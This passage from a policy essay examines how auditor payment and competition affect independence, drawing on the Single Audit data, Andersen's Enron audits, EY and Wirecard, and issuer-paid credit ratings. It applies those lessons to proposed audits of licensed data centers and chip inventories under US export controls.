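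The drop probably didn't happen because the remaining clients were better behaved. Hajda and colleagues found a proportionally similar drop among recipients that had been above $750,000 all along. They also found no meaningful difference in results between recipients just above and just below $750,000 in 2004–2012, when that figure had no legal significance. So it is hard to see why clients would have improved only if their auditor had lost business elsewhere.

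Leniency is still an inference, because the researchers couldn't observe what recipients did with the money. They also acknowledge that auditors may have cut prices to compete and then had less time for each audit. If so, the auditors may have missed violations rather than hidden them. And because recipients chose and paid their auditors throughout, the study is weaker evidence of how changing the payer would affect audits than an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, that tested this directly.

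The drop in negative opinions is about what DeAngelo's argument predicts. When an auditor loses some clients, it has less other business to lose if its reputation suffers, and each remaining client matters more. Larger auditors were also more willing to switch from a positive opinion to a negative one. Reputation may therefore restrain auditors only when they have plenty of other business.

The study also found that auditors were 3.8 percentage points less likely to keep a client for the next year after giving a negative opinion, against an average of 67 percent. Some clients hired another auditor, and others no longer had enough federal money to need one. In the invented example, a 3.8-point higher chance of losing a $2.7 million contract is an expected loss of only about $100,000, and a loss of about $2 million would be enough to deter the auditor from staying silent.

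That is far less than $53 million, and it may be the better estimate for a routine finding. But auditors decide when to issue negative opinions, and they may hold back when they expect the client to leave. The measured risk of losing a client is therefore probably too low. A report that an operator had served a barred Chinese customer would also be far more serious than most negative opinions on a grant. If BIS revoked the operator's approval, the auditor could lose the contract even if the operator didn't fire it.

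Hajda and colleagues also modeled auditors' decisions to estimate what would happen without the burden that each negative opinion places on the auditor. In the model, the share of negative opinions rose from 8.2 to 19.1 percent. They speculate that government auditors with no clients to lose might issue negative opinions at the higher rate. But the burden they removed includes the effort of a thorough audit as well as the risk to future fees. Government auditors would still have to make that effort, so the estimate probably overstates the effect of independence alone.

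### What is different about export audits

A firm that specializes in licensed data centers would have few clients, and so little to lose if it were caught hiding a problem. Suppose it audits five equally valuable operators and finds a problem at one. In the running example, the other four are worth about $10.7 million to the firm, so staying silent is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. A large consulting firm has far more to lose, possibly including work for the US government. But as at Andersen, the threat of that loss might not fully deter the people writing the report.

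The shortage of qualified auditors should help them stay independent. An operator can't easily replace its auditor if only two or three firms have the skills and the Commerce Department's approval, and BIS would notice the change. Similarly, in the Single Audit data, a negative opinion appeared to hurt auditors more where more of them competed for each client. But the shortage also makes it harder for BIS to drop a lenient firm, since there may be no other firm to take over its audits.

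Export audits are also likely to be secret, for good security reasons, so most of the people who punish bad auditors in other fields can't do so here. Investors and lenders can't lose faith in an auditor whose reports they never see, and journalists have little to report. Press coverage seems to matter to big firms. The University of Arkansas' *Study Finds 'Big 4' Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* quotes researchers who describe national news outlets as an effective watchdog over the four largest accounting firms.

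Without publicity, exposure would depend heavily on insiders. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators more than on auditors, investors or the SEC. Access to information and financial rewards both made people more likely to come forward. Staff at a data center abroad would have the information but might risk their jobs and residence permits by disclosing it. One advantage of secrecy is that other operators can't easily tell which auditors are strict and avoid them.

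An auditor has more reason to keep its client happy if it also does business with the host state. A consulting firm in the Gulf may well work for ministries and state-owned companies, which could take offense at a bad report on a national champion. If that work earned the firm $2 million a year over the same eight years, the business at risk would rise from $2.7 million to about $13.3 million. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the firm would then need to face a loss of about $267 million if exposed to be deterred from staying silent.

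Finally, a missed violation harms the US government, which doesn't pay the auditor but controls the license. Shareholders who rely on company accounts are scattered, and few have the time or knowledge to judge an auditor. BIS, by contrast, is a single agency with legal powers and access to intelligence, and it can refuse to accept a firm's reports anywhere. This power doesn't guarantee strict audits. Federal agencies could also cut off grants, and their auditors apparently became lenient anyway. But BIS can make exposure more likely by checking some of the auditor's work itself. If losing BIS's approval would cost the firm $20 million, BIS would have to catch about one omission in seven to deter the firm from staying silent just to keep the audit contract, and two in three if speaking up also put the host state's business at risk.

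## What went wrong in the audits of Enron and Wirecard

Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron are a fairly good example of payment corrupting an auditor. EY's audits of Wirecard, the other example people usually give, are a weaker one because EY's most serious mistake was to accept poor evidence that €1.9 billion existed, and German regulators who earned no audit fees from Wirecard also missed or dismissed the warnings.

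### How Enron kept debt off its books

Enron, a Houston energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had moved debt and weak investments into special purpose entities, which are companies set up for a single purpose. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave such an entity out of its own accounts if an outside investor controlled the entity and had put up at least 3 percent of its capital, with that money truly at risk. An entity with $100 million in assets could therefore borrow $97 million without the debt appearing on Enron's balance sheet.

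Enron didn't meet even this low standard. In 1997 it used an entity called Chewco to buy out its partner in an investment fund, JEDI. An Enron employee ran Chewco, and cash from JEDI secured more than half of the supposed outside investment. Chewco therefore failed the 3 percent test, and both it and JEDI belonged in Enron's accounts. When Enron corrected those accounts in November 2001, including the two entities added $628 million to its debt for 2000 and cut that year's profit by $91 million.

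Other entities, called the Raptors, hid losses. Enron created them with one of the LJM partnerships, which did deals with Enron while its own finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran them. The Raptors were supposed to compensate Enron if its investments lost value, but they relied mostly on Enron's own shares to pay, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When its investments and its share price fell together, the Raptors couldn't cover the losses.

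### What Andersen knew and what it earned

Andersen knew about much of this. It briefed Enron's directors on accounting that it considered high-risk, according to *Senate Prints 107-70*, the U.S. Senate's investigation of the board's part in the collapse. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met and decided to keep Enron as a client after discussing Fastow's conflicts of interest, Enron's disclosure of its dealings with his partnerships, and fees that they thought could reach $100 million a year. About a week later, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosures and would approve the accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

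The following month, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass belonged to the internal group that advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions, and he had objected to some of Enron's deals.

Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, concluded for Enron's board that Andersen had failed in its professional duties. Andersen replied that the board had picked the investigators to shift the blame, and that Enron had withheld vital facts about Chewco. The first complaint has some merit, since all three investigators were Enron directors. The second matters more, because an auditor can't report that an entity fails the 3 percent test without knowing where its money came from. But withheld facts about Chewco would not explain the Raptors or the treatment of Bass.

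For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. The total was about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so a limit of 10 or 15 percent on fees from one client would have allowed it. But Enron mattered far more to the partners in Houston. Andersen also earned $5.7 million for work on the partnership deals, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). That work created a self-review threat because Andersen also had to audit the deals.

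### The shredding and the end of Andersen

In October 2001, with an SEC investigation approaching, Andersen managers told staff to follow the firm's document retention policy. According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, the policy required them to destroy many documents, including some the firm knew the SEC would want. Staff shredded papers and deleted e-mails until the SEC's subpoena arrived in November.

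Prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstruction in June. The firm stopped auditing listed companies that August. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2004, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it on May 31, 2005, because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong (K&L Gates, *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). The Court did not rule that shredding the Enron documents was proper.

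By the time the Supreme Court reversed Andersen's conviction, almost nothing was left of the firm. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction* that the indictment alone had effectively destroyed it. The criminal case is weak evidence about fees. Prosecutors alleged that Andersen was protecting itself and its largest client, but the charge concerned what it did with its files, and the jury didn't have to decide why it had approved Enron's accounts.

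### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, six weeks after the verdict. The act bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal audit work, which Andersen had done for Enron. Auditors may still sell tax advice and other services that the act doesn't ban if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

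The act also requires independent directors at US listed companies to hire the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work, so a finance chief like Fastow no longer has the formal power to choose who checks his deals. The partners in charge of an audit must rotate too. But the audited company still pays the auditor. A ban on consulting would have removed about half of Andersen's income from Enron and some of its reasons to defend its own advice, but Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit contract to protect.

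The largest change was probably the creation of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision. Before that, large firms mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB gets its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select mostly riskier audits and review the auditor's files.

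The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report. They mean that the auditor approved the accounts or the financial controls without enough evidence. They don't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* give these combined rates for the Big Four, which are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers:

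| Inspection year | Inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025 the rate was 5 percent at Deloitte and EY, 9 percent at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13 percent at KPMG. At the next two firms, it was 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton. Inspectors look for risky audits, so these figures are not estimates for audits in general.

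The drop in 2025 could reflect either better audits or gentler inspections. It was too large to put down to luck, since chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times, according to a calculation in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The rate had already fallen in 2024, which suggests some real improvement. However, the PCAOB also changed a great deal in 2025. The Trump administration's SEC forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 over the year and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

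In 2026 the PCAOB still inspects firms and publishes the results, with a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and a mostly new board. *Deloitte Canada and De Visser Gray LLP receive excellent reviews* (Ellis, 2026) points out that its budget is also smaller. Regulators elsewhere haven't seen a similar improvement. Worldwide, 35 percent of inspected audits had at least one finding in 2025, up from 34 percent in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, though other countries count findings differently. If BIS checked the work of private auditors, it would not depend on their fees, but like any public inspector it would depend on whoever appoints its leaders and sets its budget.

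### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a payments company near Munich and a member of the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. On June 22, 2020, it said that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. Three days later it filed for insolvency.

The money supposedly came from "third-party acquiring". In countries where Wirecard had no license, partner companies were supposed to process card payments for merchants Wirecard had brought in and give Wirecard a share of the fees. The partners supposedly paid that share into bank accounts in Asia, where a trustee held it as security in case merchants had to refund customers. This gave Wirecard an explanation for why so much of its cash sat in accounts that weren't in its own name.

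An auditor normally checks a bank balance by writing to the bank, which replies directly so that the client can't alter the answer. For Wirecard's trustee accounts, EY relied for years on confirmations from the trustee and on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had gone at least three years without checking directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. When EY pressed for confirmation during the 2019 audit, two banks in the Philippines, where the money had supposedly moved, said that documents bearing their names were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts.

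EY had also had doubts much earlier. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, EY told Wirecard on March 16, 2017, that it lacked adequate evidence for some of the revenue booked in 2015 and 2016 and might have to qualify its opinion. EY repeated the threat on March 29, then approved the accounts without qualification on April 5. The German parliament's committee of inquiry, which drew on reports by an auditor serving as its special investigator, later wrote that it couldn't understand how EY had been able to do so based on the documents.

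In September 2016 Wirecard also hired EY, its auditor, for a forensic inquiry, "Projekt Ring", into claims that Wirecard had overpaid for three companies in India. EY stopped the inquiry in 2018 at the urging of Wirecard's management.

### The warnings and KPMG's special audit

Outsiders had raised doubts about Wirecard for years. The Financial Times began a series on its accounts in 2015. In 2016, short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, published a report accusing it of fraud. In January 2019 the newspaper described backdated contracts and inflated revenue at Wirecard's Singapore subsidiaries. That October it reported that some of 34 supposed customers of one of the partners no longer existed or denied dealing with Wirecard.

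Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees management, then hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes almost six months of work, including interviews with Wirecard's business partners in Dubai and the Philippines. For 2016 to 2018, KPMG requested the partners' transaction data and bank statements and confirmations for the escrow accounts, but received neither. The NZ Herald reported that KPMG had to rely on minutes of calls and screenshots from the partners' systems for transaction volumes. KPMG also said it couldn't conclusively assess the confirmations that Wirecard had sent to EY.

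KPMG's report didn't accuse Wirecard of fraud, and Wirecard used this to defend its accounts. Its chief executive, Markus Braun, said there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances". A few days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard argued that the revenue had passed the standard of an ordinary annual audit, and listed balance confirmations from partners and trustees among the documents it had supplied. After seeing a draft of the report, EY warned Wirecard that, on paper, KPMG couldn't account for about half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit, according to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*.

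A company can, at least for a while, present an auditor's "we could not verify this" as "they found nothing wrong". An auditor's list of what it couldn't check is therefore useful to BIS only if nobody can mistake it for a pass.

### How German regulators responded

Germany had two bodies checking company accounts. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body with a public mandate, examined them first, and BaFin, the financial regulator, could step in if needed. In February 2019, soon after the Singapore articles, BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months. It then filed a criminal complaint that named Financial Times journalists.

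The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates regulators in the European Union, reviewed how FREP and BaFin had handled Wirecard in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). FREP had missed the signals in the international press and didn't select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination when they came out, and BaFin didn't ask it to. When the two examined Wirecard in 2019, they didn't add the third-party business until October, although the press had raised serious allegations about it early that year. BaFin's accounting team didn't know about some of the relevant articles. The two bodies also disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud.

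ESMA judged that both had enough skilled staff, so a lack of resources doesn't explain this. It did find problems with BaFin's independence. BaFin reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before acting, that ESMA saw a heightened risk of political influence. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had exerted such influence. Some BaFin employees who gathered market intelligence had also traded Wirecard securities.

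Germany replaced BaFin's president in 2021 and passed a law that gave BaFin direct power to examine accounts and ended FREP's role. The same law tightened the rules on auditor rotation and raised the caps on auditors' liability.

### Sanctions and lawsuits against EY

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. The ban probably cost EY much more than its fine, which was less than 0.03 percent of the missing money.

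Investors have sued EY mainly because it can pay. About 50,000 shareholders claimed some €8.5 billion from Wirecard's insolvency estate, which holds about €650 million (Fiedler, 2025, *BGH*). In November 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled that the estate must pay ordinary creditors before shareholders, who will probably get little or nothing from it.

Their collective case against EY has failed too, though on procedural grounds. A Bavarian court ruled in February 2025 that the model proceeding, which settles common questions for thousands of investors at once, covers only claims about false information to the market, and that Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the accounts. The Bundesgerichtshof confirmed this in a March 2026 decision that became public in October, rejecting appeals by the model plaintiff and 1,076 others (Knauth, 2026, *Wirecard-Skandal*). Investors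 can still sue EY separately for breaching its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers want to restart suits that courts had suspended, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). More than six years after the collapse, German courts have yet to settle whether EY must compensate them. The Munich court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, in the criminal trial of Braun and two others.

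Wirecard's insolvency administrator asked for EY's files in September 2020. In December 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave him access to those for the 2016 to 2019 audits and Projekt Ring, but not for 2014 and 2015. The court reasoned that an audit contract also serves the economic interests of the audited company, which is therefore entitled to information about the work. Under that reasoning, a data-center operator could see its auditor's files, but BIS would need its own right of access. BIS could avoid a five-year wait by making that right a condition of the license.

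### Did fees cause these failures?

Andersen's dependence on Enron probably caused much of the audit failure. Its partners considered a forecast of $100 million in annual fees while weighing Enron's risks, and the firm removed an internal critic after Enron complained. Neither fact proves that the partners approved accounts they believed to be false. According to their summary of the February meeting, they thought they had the people and procedures to manage the risk. But an auditor under a self-interest threat would find that conclusion easy to reach and, as the SEC warned in 1950, might not notice that self-interest had influenced it.

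Evidence that fees swayed EY is weaker. Wirecard's fees were trivial for a global network with revenue of about $37 billion a year, although they would have mattered more to the partners on the account. EY's reversal between March 29 and April 5, 2017, looks like deference to the client, but EY may simply have accepted new documents too readily, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

Wirecard also paid KPMG, which nevertheless delivered a report that badly damaged the company. The supervisory board had hired KPMG for a single job, so KPMG had no yearly audit contract to lose, and it was examining another firm's work rather than its own. It also had specific allegations to test and knew that investors were waiting for the answer. EY changed its behavior in 2020, when it pursued the bank confirmations and refused to approve the accounts even though Wirecard was still paying it.

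Who paid therefore can't be the whole explanation, since the payer stayed the same while the results changed. This is still consistent with the economic argument that an auditor keeps quiet only if exposure is unlikely. KPMG's investigation made exposure much more likely, and EY may have responded to that, or it may have received evidence too bad to accept. Either way, a demand for direct evidence under outside scrutiny uncovered the problem.

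Projekt Ring is better evidence against having companies pay for their own audits. Wirecard's management could end that inquiry without threatening EY's income, because a client that commissions an investigation can usually stop it. An operator that hires its own auditor could do the same by narrowing the contract or ending it early, unless the license forbids this.

Officials can fail in similar ways without earning fees from a company they oversee, as BaFin and FREP did with Wirecard. Both were slow to doubt a prominent national company, and BaFin acted against Wirecard's critics first. A host state's inspectors could show similar deference to a data-center operator that the state treats as a national champion.

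### From bank balances to chip inventories

The weakness in EY's evidence has a close counterpart in a data center. In both cases the auditor can ask someone whom the client influences, or can go to the source:

| | Wirecard | Licensed data center |
|---|---|---|
| What the client claims | €1.9 billion is in escrow accounts | The licensed chips are in the racks |
| Evidence through the client | Trustee's letter, screenshots | Operator's inventory file |
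| Direct evidence | Bank's reply, sent straight to the auditor | Serial numbers the auditor reads from the machines |

An operator's inventory file is, if anything, weaker evidence than the trustee's letter, because the trustee was at least nominally a separate party. A letter from a contractor that runs the racks for the operator would be more comparable to the trustee's letter. Either document can agree perfectly with the client's books and still be worthless, since the same people may have produced the document and the books. An auditor should therefore get the list of serial numbers from the manufacturer and check it against the machines, choosing which racks to open without telling the operator beforehand.

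A chip auditor's job is easier than a financial auditor's in one way, because chips are physical objects that the auditor can count without relying on anyone else. Money in a bank account is only a debt that the bank owes, so a financial auditor has to rely on the bank to confirm it.

In other ways the chip auditor's job is harder. A bank statement lists what entered and left the account during the year, but a rack of servers has no such record, so proof of where the chips were between visits depends on logs that the operator usually keeps. For remote use, there may be no outside party comparable to a bank. The operator runs the network, signs up the customers and records what they do, so no regulated outsider has a second copy of the records for an auditor to request.

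Wirecard also needed lenders, who required an auditor's approval of its accounts. When EY refused to give it, talks over a credit line failed and the company collapsed within days. Diverting computing time to a barred customer leaves no comparable shortfall in a data-center operator's accounts. The customer pays like any other, perhaps at a higher price, so the operator can stay solvent for as long as nobody checks.

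## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, usually given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The issuer, the company or government that sells the bond, normally chooses the agency and pays for the rating. This creates much the same conflict of interest as a company audit, but its effect is easier to measure because one large agency used to charge investors and then switched to charging issuers. Issuers can also ask several agencies what rating they would be likely to give before deciding whose to buy, and a data-center operator could do the same with auditors.

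### Why issuers started paying

In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed US railroad bonds. No regulation depended on his grades, and most of the information behind them was public. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that investors demanded a higher return on a bond if Moody graded it lower than its market price implied, apparently because they valued his opinion itself.

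Selling ratings to investors works only if people who haven't paid can't get them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that agencies began charging issuers around the time cheap photocopying spread. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Issuers were willing to pay because a rating makes a bond easier to sell. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

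Regulators also rely on ratings. Banks and insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, and some institutions may buy only "investment grade" bonds, rated BBB or better. These institutions can't buy a bond rated just below that line, even if they think it is safe. A generous BBB satisfies these rules as well as a deserved one, so an issuer needs a high rating more than a convincing one. Some buyers also benefit from generous ratings, because they can earn the return on a risky bond while holding only the capital required for a safe one.

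The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations, according to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*. Official use of ratings continued, partly because states regulate US insurers. Egan-Jones, a small rating agency, still lists recognition by the state regulators' association among its credentials (Egan-Jones, 2026).

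### How honest agencies can produce inflated ratings

Rating shopping means getting opinions from several agencies and publishing only the most favorable. It inflates published ratings even if no agency raises its rating to please the issuer.

Suppose a bond deserves a BBB. Each agency has a 50 percent chance of getting this right, a 25 percent chance of rating the bond one step too high and a 25 percent chance of rating it one step too low. The agencies' errors are independent and cancel out on average. The issuer sees every opinion and publishes the highest:

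| Agencies consulted | Published rating too high | Published rating too low | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | none |
| 2 | 44% | 6% | 0.38 steps |
| 3 | 58% | 2% | 0.56 steps |
| 5 | 76% | 0.1% | 0.76 steps |

With three agencies, for example, the published rating is too high unless none of them errs upward, which has a probability of 0.75³, or 42 percent. An investor who knew the issuer had consulted three agencies could allow for this, but one who sees only the published rating can't. Shopping would also achieve nothing if the agencies all made the same errors.

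Issuers of ordinary US corporate bonds can't easily shop for ratings. Becker and Milbourn explain that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't suppress a low rating. The agencies can do this because listed companies publish detailed accounts. For securities built from pools of loans, much of the necessary information is private, and an issuer can prevent a rating by withholding it. Data-center audits are more like these securities, since an auditor can't inspect the racks or customer records without the operator's cooperation.

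### Three studies of ratings and fees

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference to test whether who pays affects ratings. It compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so that changes in the economy or in bond quality would affect both agencies' ratings.

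While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a category. They estimate that the higher ratings reduced the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or about $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

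The conflict of interest is the more likely explanation for S&P's higher ratings, because they rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit. The higher ratings could still be sound if S&P had been too strict before or if paying issuers gave it reassuring private information, but better information should have raised some of the other ratings too.

Becker and Milbourn studied how competition affected ratings. Fitch had long been a minor agency, but its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could use data from 1995 to 2006 to test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where Fitch grew more.

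The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch's share was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after stricter controls. Ratings also became a poorer guide to bond prices and defaults. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high. Both ratios are probably imprecise, because only about 1 percent of the companies in the sample defaulted within three years.

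Ratings shopping can't easily explain this result, since Moody's and S&P rated nearly all the bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less reason to protect it. DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms has the same logic.

The third study concerns mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of home loans. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan compared securities from large and small issuers. Large issuers bring an agency more repeat business and so have more influence over it. Among similar securities sold in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher returns on those from large issuers, which later fell further in price. This suggests that large issuers got more generous ratings and that investors partly accounted for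 this. The evidence is indirect, though, because large issuers' loans may have been worse in ways that the agencies honestly missed.

### Evidence in the agencies' favor

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) later challenged the Fitch result. It allowed for unobserved features of industries that might affect both Fitch's share and the level of ratings, and found no relationship between the two. The case that competition lowers standards is therefore weaker than the case that payment by the issuer lowers them.

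Competition can also help. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found insurers' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated. They also cite Covitz and Harrison, who found in 2003 that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P's ratings of government bonds rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, another rival, gained share. It also reports that regulatory pressure on agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

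The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model outright. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while rating nearly all of them too high. The level of a rating matters as much as the order when a regulation sets a cutoff at BBB, or when an operator either keeps or loses a license.

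Charging investors also creates a conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings of corporate bonds and found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Investors who want those returns without the extra capital requirement would welcome such upgrades. So it isn't enough for someone other than the issuer to pay, because the payer also has to want an accurate rating.

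### The Franken amendment

In May 2010 the Senate passed a financial reform bill with a provision that would have stopped issuers from choosing who gave the first rating to securities built from pools of loans. The provision became known as the Franken amendment, after Senator Al Franken of Minnesota. Its text appears in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011).

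An issuer would have had to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board, with investors holding a majority of the seats. The Board would have assigned a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or another method. It could have given more work to agencies that had performed well, but it could not have considered the issuer's preference. An agency could have refused a job if it explained why in writing.

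Under the amendment, the issuer would still have paid the agency a "reasonable fee", but it could not have rewarded a lenient agency with more work. The issuer could also have bought further ratings, provided it made clear which ones came from an agency the Board had assigned. A more favorable rating could therefore have competed with the assigned one but not replaced it. The investor majority was a weaker safeguard than it looks, because some investors also like generous ratings.

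Congress enacted a much weaker provision. Under the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), the SEC had to study the idea within two years and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". That wording reads like an order but leaves the SEC room not to create a system. If it created one, it had to use the Senate's design unless it decided that another would serve investors better.

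The SEC's staff delivered the study in December 2012, five months late. The study weighed three options, according to the law firm Orrick: assigning agencies, changing an existing program that encourages agencies to publish ratings nobody has paid them for, and finding other ways to pay agencies. The staff recommended a roundtable instead of choosing an option, and the SEC held it in May 2013.

The law listed difficulties including how to set fees, whether assignment was constitutional, and whether investors would take an assigned rating as a government endorsement. The Senate's text had required a disclaimer on every assigned rating to address that last concern. But the SEC never had to show that the problems were insurmountable, because the law let it leave the existing system in place. The amendment's failure is therefore poor evidence that assignment doesn't work, and a trial with pollution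 auditors in Gujarat is a much better test.

As of 2026, issuers still choose their rating agencies. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists no study of assigning agencies to issuers after the 2012 study. The SEC relies instead on disclosure, inspections and limits on conflicts of interest. In its staff report on 2024 inspections, the SEC (2025) described an agency where a senior employee involved in sales had also helped determine ratings, which the rules forbid. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence an analyst.

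The SEC has been strict with at least one small agency. In March 2026 it refused to exempt Egan-Jones from a rule against rating clients that provide 10 percent or more of an agency's revenue (SEC, 2026). In August it declined to let the firm rate government and asset-backed securities. Meanwhile, industry groups want to weaken the program for unpaid ratings and have asked the SEC to rescind its disclosure requirements (Ivey, 2025, *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures for Unsolicited Ratings*).

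### Shopping for an export auditor

An operator could shop for an auditor without asking anyone to lie. It might have a large customer that is owned by a trust and shows some signs of Chinese control. Before hiring an auditor, it could ask several accredited firms how they treat such ownership. If each firm independently has a 70 percent chance of reporting the customer, an operator that asks three firms and hires the most lenient cuts that chance to 34 percent, because the customer is reported only if all three would report it. With five firms, the chance is 17 percent.

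A license that accepts a report from any accredited auditor would encourage operators to shop for a lenient one, just as investment-grade rules encourage issuers to shop for ratings. Even the most lenient firm's report would satisfy the license. Accrediting more firms would make auditors easier to replace, but it would also give operators more opinions to choose from. Detailed standards would help by making firms' judgments more alike. For example, BIS could specify what evidence an auditor needs before treating a trust as free of Chinese control.

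BIS is better placed than bond investors to compare auditors because it is a single expert reader. It could see every audit report and notice which firms rarely find problems. It can also refuse a report, whereas an investor can't change the regulation that makes a rating count. BIS is also allowed to question an auditor's methods and conclusions. By contrast, Kane (2020), then the SEC's head of credit ratings, pointed out that the SEC cannot regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

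But comparing auditors takes a lot of audits. If a competent, honest firm would find a serious violation at one site in five, it would have a 33 percent chance of finding none at five sites. BIS would need to see 14 clean reports in a row before the chance of such a firm producing them fell below 5 percent. Few firms are likely to audit that many licensed data centers soon, and a firm with a clean record may just have careful clients. Investors can check old ratings against bond defaults, which eventually become public, but BIS may never learn that a barred company used an operator's chips. BIS may also prefer not to find fault with an operator it has approved, like investors who own a bond and don't want it downgraded.

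BIS could make it harder for operators to shop for a lenient auditor by requiring them to name every auditor they approached, and requiring those auditors to send BIS any preliminary views they gave. An operator could still learn from its lawyers or other operators which auditors were lenient. But if an operator had consulted four auditors and hired the only one that saw no problem with a customer, BIS would know to investigate that customer.

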